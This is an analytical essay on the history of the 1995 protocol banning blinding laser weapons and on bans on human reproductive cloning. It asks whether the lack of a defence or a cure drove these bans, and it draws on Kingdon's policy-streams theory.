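Arkin (1995) reports in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* that Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Government experts discussed the idea briefly at conferences in the mid-1970s, but they had little information and some thought such weapons unlikely in the near future.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland took a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross. The draft noted that armies might use lasers to blind people permanently and that this "may be considered already prohibited" by existing law. A few states interested in the weapons opposed it. Most others stayed out of the argument because they thought battlefield lasers were science fiction, though they had heard of plans for lasers in space. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly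 that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

The US Army's lawyers used these failures to argue that the weapons were legal. W. Hays Parks, who prepared the 1988 memorandum, reasoned that nobody would need a new rule if the old ones already prohibited them. His stronger arguments concerned the ban itself. Bullets, mines and shell fragments had always blinded soldiers, and unlike lasers they often killed them too. No law required that a soldier's wounds heal when the war ended. A ban would also be inconsistent, since a crew using a laser to measure the distance to a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but could not turn the same beam on a man walking ten metres away. The ICRC replied that the law of war often depends on intention. Armies may not attack civilians, though they may lawfully kill some by accident, and nobody considers the rule worthless for that reason.

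After the 1986 conference, the ICRC's staff began to look through military journals for signs that armies were developing the weapons. They found enough to convene a meeting in June 1989, and three more followed.

The first meeting brought together laser engineers, military experts, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. They learned that a beam that can disable a sensor has much the same energy and wavelength as one that damages an eye, so a weapon against equipment would usually work against people too. According to Inter Press Service, a military psychologist told the ICRC that soldiers especially fear being blinded. Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer, warned that the cost to society of caring for the blind probably fell outside the legal meaning of unnecessary suffering, though he thought it could still be a political reason for a new treaty.

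Specialists in lasers and their effects on the eye met on 31 May and 1 June 1990. They examined the weapons' characteristics, the injuries and possible protection, and concluded that there would be more eye casualties than any army's medical service could handle.

The third meeting, in November 1990, was held to answer the claim that blindness was no worse than other war wounds. Surgeons, other doctors and psychiatrists who had treated such wounds compared the resulting disabilities. They heard that in several West African countries blind people over 30 died at three to four times the rate of sighted people of the same age. The ICRC estimated that if the weapons spread, between a quarter and a half of all casualties might be eye injuries, against 5% to 9% in the Vietnam War. That estimate was speculative, since no army had used the weapons on a large scale. The American lawyers had some evidence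 on severity too, since US government disability tables rated permanent blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities. But those tables were a guide to compensation, and the doctors were asking how a person manages after suddenly losing a sense that provides 80% to 90% of the information the brain receives.

Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting, in April 1991, in a personal capacity, along with several of the scientists. The group disagreed about the existing law but largely favoured a treaty, and it suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

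Their governments moved more slowly. The ICRC prepared a resolution condemning blinding as a method of warfare for the next Red Cross conference, due in late 1991, but the conference did not take place. In 1993 the ICRC published the findings of all four meetings as a book, *Blinding Weapons*, and sent it to every state. Doswald-Beck, who edited it, noticed that articles about the weapons had begun to say only that they dazzle, and not that they blind at closer range.

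A volume of expert reports was not much use to campaigners, so in September 1994 the ICRC also issued its eight-page brochure, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Medical Association and associations of blind people and veterans joined the campaign. Thirteen countries spoke about lasers at a preparatory meeting for the CCW conference in August 1994, and 12 of them favoured a ban, a number that rose to 25 by January 1995.

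### The American reversal

The United States was still opposed. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, told the January meeting that the difficulties for legitimate uses of lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". In February, President Clinton wrote to Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums that talks on lasers might draw attention away from landmines. Peters calls this unconvincing, since the three were leading supporters of a ban on landmines. But other governments shared this worry, and the mine negotiations were in trouble.

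Two disclosures that spring made the weapons seem much less like science fiction. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia, and its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major application. In May, Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identified ten American programmes, most of them unknown to the public and most of Congress.

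The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. The Army wanted about 2,500 of them. It described the LCMS as a device for disrupting enemy sights and sensors. The laser could disrupt a camera that sends its picture to a screen, but binoculars and ordinary gunsights contain nothing to jam, so the beam passes through the glass and injures the person looking through it. Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapon's real target was often the eye. It also obtained an admission from the Army that tactics and doctrine for using the LCMS had not yet been worked out.

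Doswald-Beck writes that the two disclosures ended many ministries' indifference, and that the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and the ICRC's own contacts prompted a high-level Pentagon review. Some American officers were already uneasy. When the Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia early in 1995, their commander, Anthony Zinni, refused to let troops dazzle anyone with them. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress asked defence secretary William Perry to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind.

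The Army nevertheless signed a $16.8 million contract on 31 August for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training versions. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban their use. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had worded the policy so that every existing programme could continue. That suspicion proved wrong for the LCMS, which the deputy defence secretary ordered the Army to end on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were still negotiating the protocol.

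Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. Jan Lodal, a senior policy official, said that whether or not it was legal, many people were uncomfortable with it and there were "no ascertainable military requirements". The Pentagon's spokesman described the decision as a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading, and Arkin and McCall both connect the decision with the Chinese laser. The Marine Corps had warned that enemies with such lasers could make it too dangerous for its troops to use binoculars and rangefinders. Nobody in these accounts said that the Pentagon changed its mind because goggles had failed or surgeons could not treat the injury.

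### What the protocol says

The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Its main business was landmines, so Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the laser talks, set aside only four half-days for them. China, which had not said whether it would support a protocol, announced on the second day that it was ready to negotiate. On 3 October a small group of states settled the most disputed wording and presented it to the others as the only possible compromise. The conference adopted the protocol, which has four short articles, on 13 October.

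Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether blinding is their only purpose in combat or one of several. The quoted words came from Perry's policy, and delegates disagreed about their meaning. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and Britain would have preferred "primarily". The American delegates said the ban would cover a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The ICRC persuaded the conference to put the American explanation into the text, so a government cannot escape the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second purpose.

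The words "unenhanced vision" narrowed the article. They cover the naked eye and the eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The American delegates wanted the phrase in order to exclude systems used against optical equipment, which leaves people looking through binoculars or a gunsight less clearly protected.

Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer the weapons to anyone, whether a state or not. Austria argued that, without this rule, a party might supply them to a country that had not joined. Supporters of a ban on production got only a note that a later conference might return to the subject. Hoffmann agreed with the objectors that such a ban would need intrusive verification.

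Supporters of a strong ban made their biggest concession on Article 2. The January draft would have prohibited using any laser to blind people as a method of warfare, whatever its designer had intended. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded somebody with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Britain said that it would have to restrict ordinary lasers, and that other weapons would become less accurate. Germany replied that governments should worry about the victims of blinding, not about potential war criminals. It proposed forbidding orders to blind, but China objected that this would not cover a soldier acting on his own initiative.

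The final article requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use any laser system, including by training their troops. This places the duty on states and makes the individual soldier's liability less clear. But the article covers ordinary rangefinders as well as special weapons. Some delegates said informally that the precautions could include eye-safe rangefinders, which several armies were beginning to introduce.

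Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military lasers. Rangefinders and target designators needed some such exemption, and few delegates disputed it. Late on 3 October, negotiators added the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Arkin reads this as limiting the ban to lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck disagrees, arguing that a laser does nothing to a pair of binoculars, so if a soldier points one at them, the user's blindness is a direct result, not an incidental one. Her reading of "incidental" is more natural, but a government that prefers Arkin's interpretation could cite the added words.

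Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It sets the threshold at visual acuity below 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. The United States had suggested 20/400, which would have counted fewer injuries as blindness. John Marshall, an expert on laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised against any such figure. Doctors had developed the measure largely for cataracts, which blur vision, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell whether a party had broken the rules, and one added that weapons designers would need it too.

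The delegates also dropped an article on compliance for lack of time. They had agreed that the protocol should apply in civil wars, and planned to copy the wording from the revised landmine rules. When the landmine talks broke down, they had no text to copy.

Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared that they understood the protocol to prohibit deliberate blinding with lasers. The American delegation objected to such statements. The Army went further in a November 1995 legal analysis, arguing that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier and had meant to stop only mass blinding. Leahy and Evans complained that this reading would make the protocol meaningless. Perry rejected it in May 1996 and said that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use.

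### The missing defence or the deliberate blinding

The protocol's text is the best evidence of which argument counted for more. A rangefinder can cause the same retinal burn as a blinding weapon, and surgeons can do no more to treat it. Yet governments banned the weapon and required only precautions with the rangefinder, so the lack of a cure cannot explain why they treated the two differently. They differ in purpose, since the weapon exists to blind people and the rangefinder to measure distance. Engineers could also make the rangefinder safe for the eyes without stopping it from doing its job.

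The articles do not mention eye protection, so a weapon designed to blind would remain illegal even if every soldier had perfect goggles. Article 4 does include incurability in its definition of permanent blindness, so the lack of a treatment helped to set the limits of the ban. If surgeons learned to restore a burnt retina, a government could argue that a weapon causing that injury no longer blinded permanently.

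The moral objection also came before the ICRC's experts began work in 1989. In 1987, Sweden told the General Assembly that existing humanitarian principles arguably prohibited methods of warfare intended to cause irreversible eye injury. When the conference adopted the protocol, Yves Sandoz of the ICRC told delegates that people would understand it as states refusing to let men deliberately blind other men. Peters thinks the case against the weapons may depend largely on the simple belief that they are horrific, and notes that governments banned poison gas and exploding bullets without any objective analysis of suffering.

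The technical findings countered the US Army's claims that soldiers could protect themselves and that blindness was an ordinary wound. They also gave officials who disliked the weapon evidence to put to their ministers. Without them, the ICRC would have found it harder to answer the sceptics. But the historical claim behind the argument from precedent needs qualifying in this case. An influential body did conclude, before the ban, that neither defence nor treatment would work, but it used that conclusion to support an objection that did not depend on it.

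### Whether the ban was cheap

Campaigners now offer Protocol IV as a model for banning autonomous weapons, so it matters how much governments gave up to get it. A sceptic would say they gave up very little. Goldblat welcomes the protocol in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* but accepts that the weapons had limited military use. Human Rights Watch reached the same view after interviewing people deeply involved in the American programmes. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. Its operator cannot easily tell whether it has hit anyone. It could stop a sniper only if it were exactly in line with the sniper's scope. The LCMS weighed 42 pounds with its power unit, and each one would have cost between $85,000 and $100,000.

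By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons over two decades without fully fielding any of them. It sent two types to the Gulf War but used neither as a weapon. Before agreeing to any ban, Britain and the United States made sure that the lasers armies did value, for measuring distance and guiding bombs, would stay legal.

Supporters of the ban reply that the weapons were about to spread. In a 1998 statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998), the ICRC said they were "on the verge of large-scale production" when states adopted the protocol. Human Rights Watch listed reported research programmes in the United States, France, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Germany. China was looking for foreign buyers for a laser that could blind people permanently at two to three kilometres. American studies in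 the early 1980s had described such weapons as highly effective, and the US Army planned to spend $275 million on the LCMS.

Some of this is overstated. The August 1995 contract was for 50 weapons for further tests, and the Pentagon was to hold another review in early 1997 before full production. An American military intelligence centre also thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, which casts some doubt on the usual description of the protocol as a ban on a weapon never used in battle. The protocol was still pre-emptive in the sense that no army had yet deployed the weapons widely.

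The two sides are closer than they seem, because a weapon of little use to an army with guided missiles can still appeal to guerrillas or terrorists, who would value a small, silent device that was easy to copy and hide. This made a ban attractive to the major powers, which would lose only a marginal weapon and might keep it from people who could use it against their troops. The ICRC told governments both that the weapons would spread rapidly and that giving them up would not mean losing any important military capability.

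The cancellation of the LCMS is the best evidence that the ban involved some military sacrifice. In 1994 an Army legal review had concluded that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, because its main purpose was to disrupt optical devices. The final protocol covers more than weapons designed solely to blind, but its exemption for lasers used against optical equipment would have given the Army a reasonable case for keeping the LCMS. The Pentagon cancelled it anyway, five weeks into the production contract. The Army had spent about $23 million on the programme, a small sum by its standards, and no account of the decision suggests that commanders fought hard to save it. The American chiefs of staff did fight for anti-personnel mines, which they believed would save their soldiers' lives, and the United States stayed out of the Ottawa Convention.

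## Human reproductive cloning: bans based on a safety judgement that could change

Scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal in February 1997. By June, a US government commission had advised Congress to ban human cloning, but only for three to five years, because its members thought the procedure was too dangerous to try on people and knew this could change. The treaties on mines and blinding lasers have no expiry date, because the governments behind them were not waiting for safer versions of these weapons. Cloning is therefore the best of the three cases for studying what happens to a ban when its stated reason may disappear.

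### How nuclear transfer works

Dolly the sheep was born at the Roslin Institute in Scotland on 5 July 1996. *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) describes how she was made. The team grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe, then for five days gave them less of the serum that fed them, so that they stopped dividing and entered a resting state. They removed the chromosomes from unfertilised eggs taken from ewes of another breed. An electric pulse fused each egg with one udder cell and started the egg dividing, as a sperm normally would. The team kept the embryos in the tied-off oviducts of sheep for six days, then moved those that had developed far enough into surrogate ewes.

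They fused 277 eggs in this way. Only 29 grew into embryos fit for transfer, and one of the 13 ewes that received them became pregnant. The success rate was one in 277 per fused egg (0.36%) and one in 29 per transferred embryo (3.4%). *Human Cloning* (Johnson and Williams, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, mistakenly states that all 277 were transferred to surrogates, which makes the success rate per transferred embryo look almost ten times lower than it was. In the wider experiment, which also used cells from an embryo and a fetus, the ewes lost 62% of the fetuses detected by early scans, compared with about 6% after natural mating.

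The main difficulty in cloning is reprogramming, which means resetting a body cell's genes so that an embryo can develop. Many of the genes an embryo needs are switched off in a body cell, and the egg has only a few days to reset them. Eggs and sperm prepare for this during the long process in which they form. Cloning can also disturb imprinting, the chemical marks that make some genes behave differently depending on which parent they came from. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), by an expert panel of the US National Academies, identifies these two failures as the most likely causes of the defects in cloned animals.

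By then scientists had cloned sheep, cattle, goats, pigs and mice, and many of the clones were healthy. Dolly had lambs, and one laboratory cloned mice from clones for six generations. But failures far outnumbered normal births in every species. Many clones were oversized or had faulty placentas, lungs, kidneys or hearts. When ordinary pregnancies fail, they usually fail early, but clones died throughout pregnancy and soon after birth. This endangered the mothers too, and in one study four of 13 pregnant cows died of complications.

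Dolly's death is weak evidence of harm from cloning. She had arthritis and unusually short telomeres, the caps on the ends of DNA that wear down with age. But she was put down at six because of lung tumours caused by a virus that had also infected other sheep at the institute, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly*.

### What the American panels concluded in 1997 and 2002

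In *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) concluded that nobody should attempt to create a child by nuclear transfer. Its members agreed on this because the technique was "not safe to use in humans at this time". They recommended a federal law with a sunset clause that would oblige Congress to revisit the question after three to five years, with a report from an oversight body due before then. They also wanted the law not to restrict research on animals or human cells.

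NBAC's *Legal and Policy Considerations* explains why the ban should have a sunset clause rather than last until it is repealed. Few people would ever want to clone themselves, so no strong lobby would form to change the law even if cloning became safe. With a sunset clause, those who want to keep the ban must make the case for renewing it. The commission also acknowledged that legislators cannot know which year the important evidence will arrive, and that a temporary ban reassures the public less than a permanent one.

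President Clinton proposed a bill that would impose a five-year ban on human reproductive cloning. A White House Domestic Policy Council document listed the time limit as one of the bill's strengths, noting that opinion had changed about artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies. Campaigners at RAFI, now the ETC Group, replied that "a five year ban is no ban at all". They expected that no doctor would dare to try cloning a person for at least five years, so the ban would expire before anyone was likely to break it. Their objection to a fixed date was sensible, but they assumed that the technique would improve much faster than it has.

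The National Academies' panel, which reported in January 2002, considered only scientific and medical questions. It unanimously supported a legally enforceable ban on placing a cloned human embryo in a womb, and wanted experts to review the evidence within five years. Although the panel objected only on safety grounds, it said lawmakers should reconsider the ban only if a new review found the procedure likely to be safe and effective, and a broad national discussion also suggested that a change was warranted.

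The panel's safety standard required cloned animals, including monkeys or apes, to show no more abnormalities than children born through existing fertility treatment, unless researchers could prove that humans were less prone to the defects. Doctors would also need ways to check that a cloned human embryo had been correctly reprogrammed and imprinted, and to detect cloning defects during pregnancy. Both proposals include a review, so they amount to moratoriums. But the panel contrasted its ban with a moratorium or a voluntary system, which it expected to deter fewer people.

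Three people who planned to clone humans had put their case to the panel in August 2001. They were Brigitte Boisselier of Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, and the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos. They argued in part that human embryos might escape the defects because one gene imprinted in mice is not imprinted in people. The panel replied that people may have as many as 100 other imprinted genes, and that serious defects had appeared in clones of all five species cloned so far.

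The would-be cloners' better argument was that the nutrient fluids used to grow animal embryos caused most of the damage, and that fertility clinics had more suitable fluids. They were partly right. Sheep and cattle embryos grown in the laboratory can produce oversized offspring even without cloning, and this does not happen with human embryos. But mice, goats and pigs do not have that problem either, and cloning them still failed most of the time. The would-be cloners also proposed testing embryos and aborting abnormal fetuses. The panel answered that the relevant tests did not exist and that some defects, such as those in the lungs, would not show until birth.

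Finally, they argued that willing adults should be free to take the risk. The panel replied that nobody could tell volunteers how large the risk was, and that most of it would fall on a child who cannot consent. Better animal results would make it possible to tell volunteers the size of the risk, but the first human clone would still be the subject of an experiment they had not consented to.

### Objections that would outlast the danger

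Some objections to cloning depend more than others on how well it works. The safety argument depends on it entirely. The identity argument is partly a prediction that children would suffer from living in the shadow of the person they were copied from, or would feel less free to become someone else. Evidence could in principle refute this prediction, and the National Academies' panel stressed that clones are not exact replicas, since they grow in different wombs and have different lives. The third argument is that choosing a child's whole genetic makeup in advance uses the child as a means, like a product made to order, and that this violates human dignity however healthy and happy the child turns out to be.

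For people who hold the dignity view, safety is a secondary argument against cloning. The New Atlantis' *Recommendations*, part of a report by American opponents of all human cloning, calls cloning to produce children inherently unethical because it would turn procreation into manufacturing, then adds that the first attempts would be dangerous.

NBAC's members could not agree on these other objections, which they described as partly speculative, partly theological and partly based on values that not all Americans share. They also had a legal reason to prefer the safety argument. If American courts treated cloning as part of the constitutional right to have children, a ban based on speculative psychological harm would face the strictest scrutiny, while one based on physical danger to the child would be much easier to defend. In one chapter of its report, the commission called the physical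 risk "sufficient" to justify a prohibition, but in the next it said only that the risk "might be".

According to Johnson and Williams, the members of President Bush's bioethics council voted unanimously against reproductive cloning in 2002, but they too could not agree on whether they objected only on safety grounds or on which moral objection mattered most.

Safety was therefore the reason that people with different beliefs could all accept, though not necessarily each person's main reason. Some of the opposition was also older than the evidence. NBAC records that in December 1996, two months before the public heard of Dolly, the British biologist Anne McLaren listed cloning by nuclear transfer among areas of research that were widely considered unacceptable and often prohibited by law.

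### What national and European laws say

The texts of the laws seldom mention safety. The United Kingdom's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". Parliament passed it within weeks of a High Court ruling that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. The Act contained no reason for the ban, no expiry date and no exception for a safe procedure. It did not forbid making cloned embryos for research, so it cannot have rested on a belief that creating such embryos is wrong in itself. Parliament later replaced the Act with a general rule about which embryos a clinic may place in a woman, and this rule also banned reproductive cloning.

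The preamble to the Council of Europe's 1998 protocol describes the deliberate creation of genetically identical people as an "instrumentalisation of human beings" contrary to human dignity. It also mentions medical, psychological and social difficulties, but the prohibition has no exception for a procedure that avoids them, and states may not suspend it. A perfectly safe method would therefore remain illegal in the countries that have ratified the protocol, which do not include Britain or Germany.

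Laws also differ in how they define the forbidden act. American bills usually describe a specific technique, nuclear transfer, while Canada's 2004 law forbids creating a human clone "by using any technique", as The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* explains. The Canadian wording also covers splitting an embryo to make twins and any method scientists may invent later. The American wording gives researchers more certainty about what is legal, but it might not cover a new technique.

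The Center for Genetics and Society counts about 46 national bans but names only 31 of the countries. The New Atlantis counts more than 30 countries by 2005, but only those with bans on all human cloning, including for research. The totals also depend on whether government guidelines count as bans and on how to classify the United States, which has many state bans but no national one. The figure of 46 is best read as a rough minimum.

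### Why the United States has no federal ban

Both parties in Congress wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about research cloning. Most Republicans supported bills to ban making any cloned human embryo. Most Democrats supported bills to ban only placing one in a womb, so that scientists could use cloned embryos as a source of stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue.

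Supporters of a total ban argued that a partial one would be impossible to enforce, because once laboratories legally held cloned embryos, somebody would eventually implant one. They also called partial bans "clone-and-kill" laws, because a scientist who may make an embryo but may not implant it can only freeze or destroy it. Opponents of a total ban believed it would stop research that might lead to treatments for diabetes or Parkinson's disease. The National Academies' panel agreed with the opponents. It thought criminal penalties for implantation would be a sufficient deterrent, and it noted that none of its findings about danger to women and children applied to an embryo that never enters a womb.

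The House of Representatives passed a total ban by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not vote on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban limited to reproductive cloning by 204 votes to 213. In practice, many legislators preferred no law to the one the other side wanted.

The lack of a law was easier to accept because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, offered a substitute. In 1998 it announced that anyone wanting to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. This was regulation rather than prohibition, since the agency could grant permission once those questions were answered. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has this power, which depends on treating a cloned embryo as a drug or a biological product. The biotechnology industry and the main association of fertility doctors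 thought the agency's authority was enough and preferred it to a new law.

Some US states meanwhile passed their own bans on reproductive cloning. Johnson and Williams counted 12 in June 2005, and The New Atlantis listed 17 a decade later. More than half of the states still had no law on the subject, including Oregon, where scientists derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

### How the United Nations convention failed

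In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning only. Almost every government opposed the birth of a cloned child, and the two sponsors hoped to turn that agreement into law quickly and leave research cloning for later, even though Germany itself banned both.

The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and the Holy See, among others, insisted that a treaty ban research cloning as well as reproductive cloning. They held that leaving research cloning out would in effect approve it. Countries such as Britain, which had just authorised research cloning, would not sign such a treaty. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put off the decision. A year later the governments gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on the non-binding declaration instead.

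The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks states to outlaw every type of human cloning "inasmuch as" these practices conflict with human dignity and with protecting human life. A government can take this to mean that all cloning is incompatible with dignity, or that it need ban only the forms that are. Despite this ambiguity, Britain, India and South Korea voted against it. The declaration is not a treaty, so The New Atlantis is mistaken in describing it as "ratified" by the 84 countries that voted for it.

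The sponsors had tried much the same approach that had worked for blinding lasers. Protocol IV passed because it exempted the rangefinders and target designators that armies valued, and few delegates thought those devices wrong in themselves. But many governments thought it wrong to create human embryos and destroy them for research, so they saw an exemption for that research as permission for a second wrong. A narrow ban is easier to agree on only if its supporters can tolerate what it leaves out. Here, the supporters of the narrower and wider bans each refused the other's text, even to get the part they agreed on.

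It is harder to judge who was right to hold out. The promised treatments were much further away than the debate suggested. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 2005, but his university later found that he had fabricated the results. Others feared that research cloning would lead to the birth of a cloned child, but nobody has proved that this has happened. Clonaid announced a cloned baby in December 2002 and later claimed 13, but never produced the genetic tests it had promised.

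### How far the technique has improved

The bans allowed animal research to continue, and the most relevant results come from monkeys, which the National Academies' panel had specifically wanted evidence on. In 2018 a Chinese team reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. According to Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018), 79 embryos in 21 surrogates led to six pregnancies and two live births. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge thought so few births made it hard to favour the method over splitting embryos.

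Those two monkeys came from the cells of a fetus. The team also tried cells from adults, which anyone wanting to copy a living person would need. According to a reader's notes on the paper at the annotation site Hypothesis, those attempts led to 22 pregnancies in 42 surrogates and two infants that soon died. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2019) describes the next attempt, which was more successful. It used skin-type cells from a monkey that had already been born and produced five clones from 325 embryos.

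Liao, Zhang and colleagues then tried to clone rhesus monkeys, a closely related species, in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2024). They put 484 cloned embryos into 96 surrogates. One infant was born alive, and it died within a day. Compared with embryos made by injecting sperm into eggs, the cloned embryos had lost many of the chemical marks on their DNA, including some of those responsible for imprinting. The placentas were overgrown and calcified. The National Academies' panel had suspected these kinds of failure 22 years earlier.

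To get around the faulty placenta, the team injected the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the body, into the outer shell of an embryo made with sperm, which forms the placenta. They transferred 11 of these combined embryos to seven surrogates. One healthy male was born and was still alive more than two years later.

| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
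| Dolly, born 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Crab-eating macaques, fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Crab-eating macaques, gene-edited donor, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 1, died within a day |
| Rhesus monkeys, replaced placenta, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Roslin team let embryos grow for six days and transferred only the survivors, while the 2019 team transferred theirs after a few cell divisions. A single success could easily be luck, so one birth from 11 embryos is weak evidence of a large improvement over one from 484. Liao and colleagues also began with 113 embryos to obtain those 11. If doctors used the method on people, they would have to take apart a normally fertilised embryo for every attempt, so fixing the safety problem this way would strengthen the objection to destroying embryos.

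Some other species are easier to clone. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* (2025) describes two foals cloned from the frozen cells of a wild horse, in work that placed 11 embryos in 11 mares. Liao and colleagues put the usual rate of live births at 1% to 3% for most mammals and 5% to 20% for cattle. *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts using improved somatic cell nuclear transfer in common marmosets* (2025) describes newer work on primates, in which researchers grew cloned marmoset embryos to obtain stem cells and did not try to produce a birth. Only 14.5% of the embryos reached the stage at which stem cells can be taken, and some genes in the resulting cells behaved abnormally.

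None of this comes close to meeting the 2002 standard, under which cloned primates must have no more defects than children born through fertility treatment. After almost 30 years, the safety problems have not been fixed, though both American panels thought they could be. We therefore don't yet know whether the bans would last if cloning became safe.

### What happened when laws came up for review

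Congress never passed a ban, so neither of the reviews that the two panels recommended took effect in federal law. Some states adopted expiry dates. Louisiana's ban expired in July 2003, although cloning was no safer than when the state banned it. Rhode Island's law was due to expire in July 2010, but The New Atlantis lists the state among those with a ban in 2015, so legislators evidently kept it. In 2005 Iowa prohibited both kinds of cloning, but by 2015 it prohibited only the reproductive kind.

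Australia's parliament banned both reproductive and research cloning of human embryos in 2002 and required an independent review within three years. In December 2005 the review committee, chaired by the retired judge John Lockhart, recommended keeping the ban on reproductive cloning but allowing scientists to clone embryos for research under licence, provided they destroyed the embryos within 14 days. Members of parliament had a conscience vote, and the change passed the Senate by two votes in late 2006. A second review, in 2011, again recommended keeping reproductive cloning illegal.

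The Australian review clause therefore worked, but on the part of the law that people disagreed about. The safety of cloning a child had not changed much by 2005, and hardly anyone was asking to do it. Support for research cloning had grown, and scientists and patients' groups were ready to argue for it. This fits NBAC's prediction that a ban with few opponents would survive even if its original reason no longer held, and it suggests that a review date mainly helps people whose cause already has supporters.

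## Whether the lack of a fix is what put these bans on the agenda

Influential bodies concluded that mines, blinding lasers and human cloning had no adequate remedy before governments adopted most of the bans, but that does not show that their conclusions led governments to act. Landmines and cloning reached the agenda before these bodies published their conclusions. According to Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), France asked the UN Secretary-General in February 1993 to convene a conference on landmines. The ICRC called for a total ban a year later and published its case against self-destructing mines three years later. President Clinton asked NBAC to study cloning within days of the news about Dolly, before the commission had begun to consider how dangerous it was.

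Lasers are the only case in which the technical findings came first, and Mines Action Canada credits the ICRC's expert reports with helping to put lasers on the CCW's agenda. Even there, delegates mostly gave other reasons for a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which draws on the records of the 1995 conference, names five concerns that helped motivate the protocol. Delegates thought the weapons offended public conscience, threatened civilians and would spread to irresponsible users. They also wanted to clarify the law and to protect legitimate lasers. The lack of a defence is not on the list, although Argentina argued for a protocol partly because protection was "virtually impossible". Human Rights Watch chose concerns that also applied to autonomous weapons, so the list may leave out the lack of a defence even if it mattered to delegates.

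The claim that these judgements put the bans on the agenda is therefore wrong for mines and cloning and only partly right for lasers. The judgements could still have mattered later, when governments were choosing how to respond to a problem they had already taken up.

### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon separated those two stages in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In his account, three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently. Events and statistics draw attention to problems. Specialists develop proposals, often with some other problem in mind. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. He rejected the idea that officials identify a problem, ask experts for options and pick the best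 one. Major policy change becomes possible when the three streams come together in a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone can use them.

In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) suggest that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. Because attention moves on within months and a serious proposal can take years to prepare, campaigners and officials work out their solutions early and wait for a suitable problem to come along. In Kingdon's account, a proposal is more likely to survive the wait if specialists think it would work, it fits their values, its cost is tolerable, the public finds it acceptable, and it has a reasonable chance of support from elected politicians.

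The weapons bans are puzzling if politicians lose interest in problems that have no solution. The ICRC told governments that goggles could not protect soldiers from lasers and that surgeons could not repair the injury, and these arguments should have hurt its campaign for a ban.

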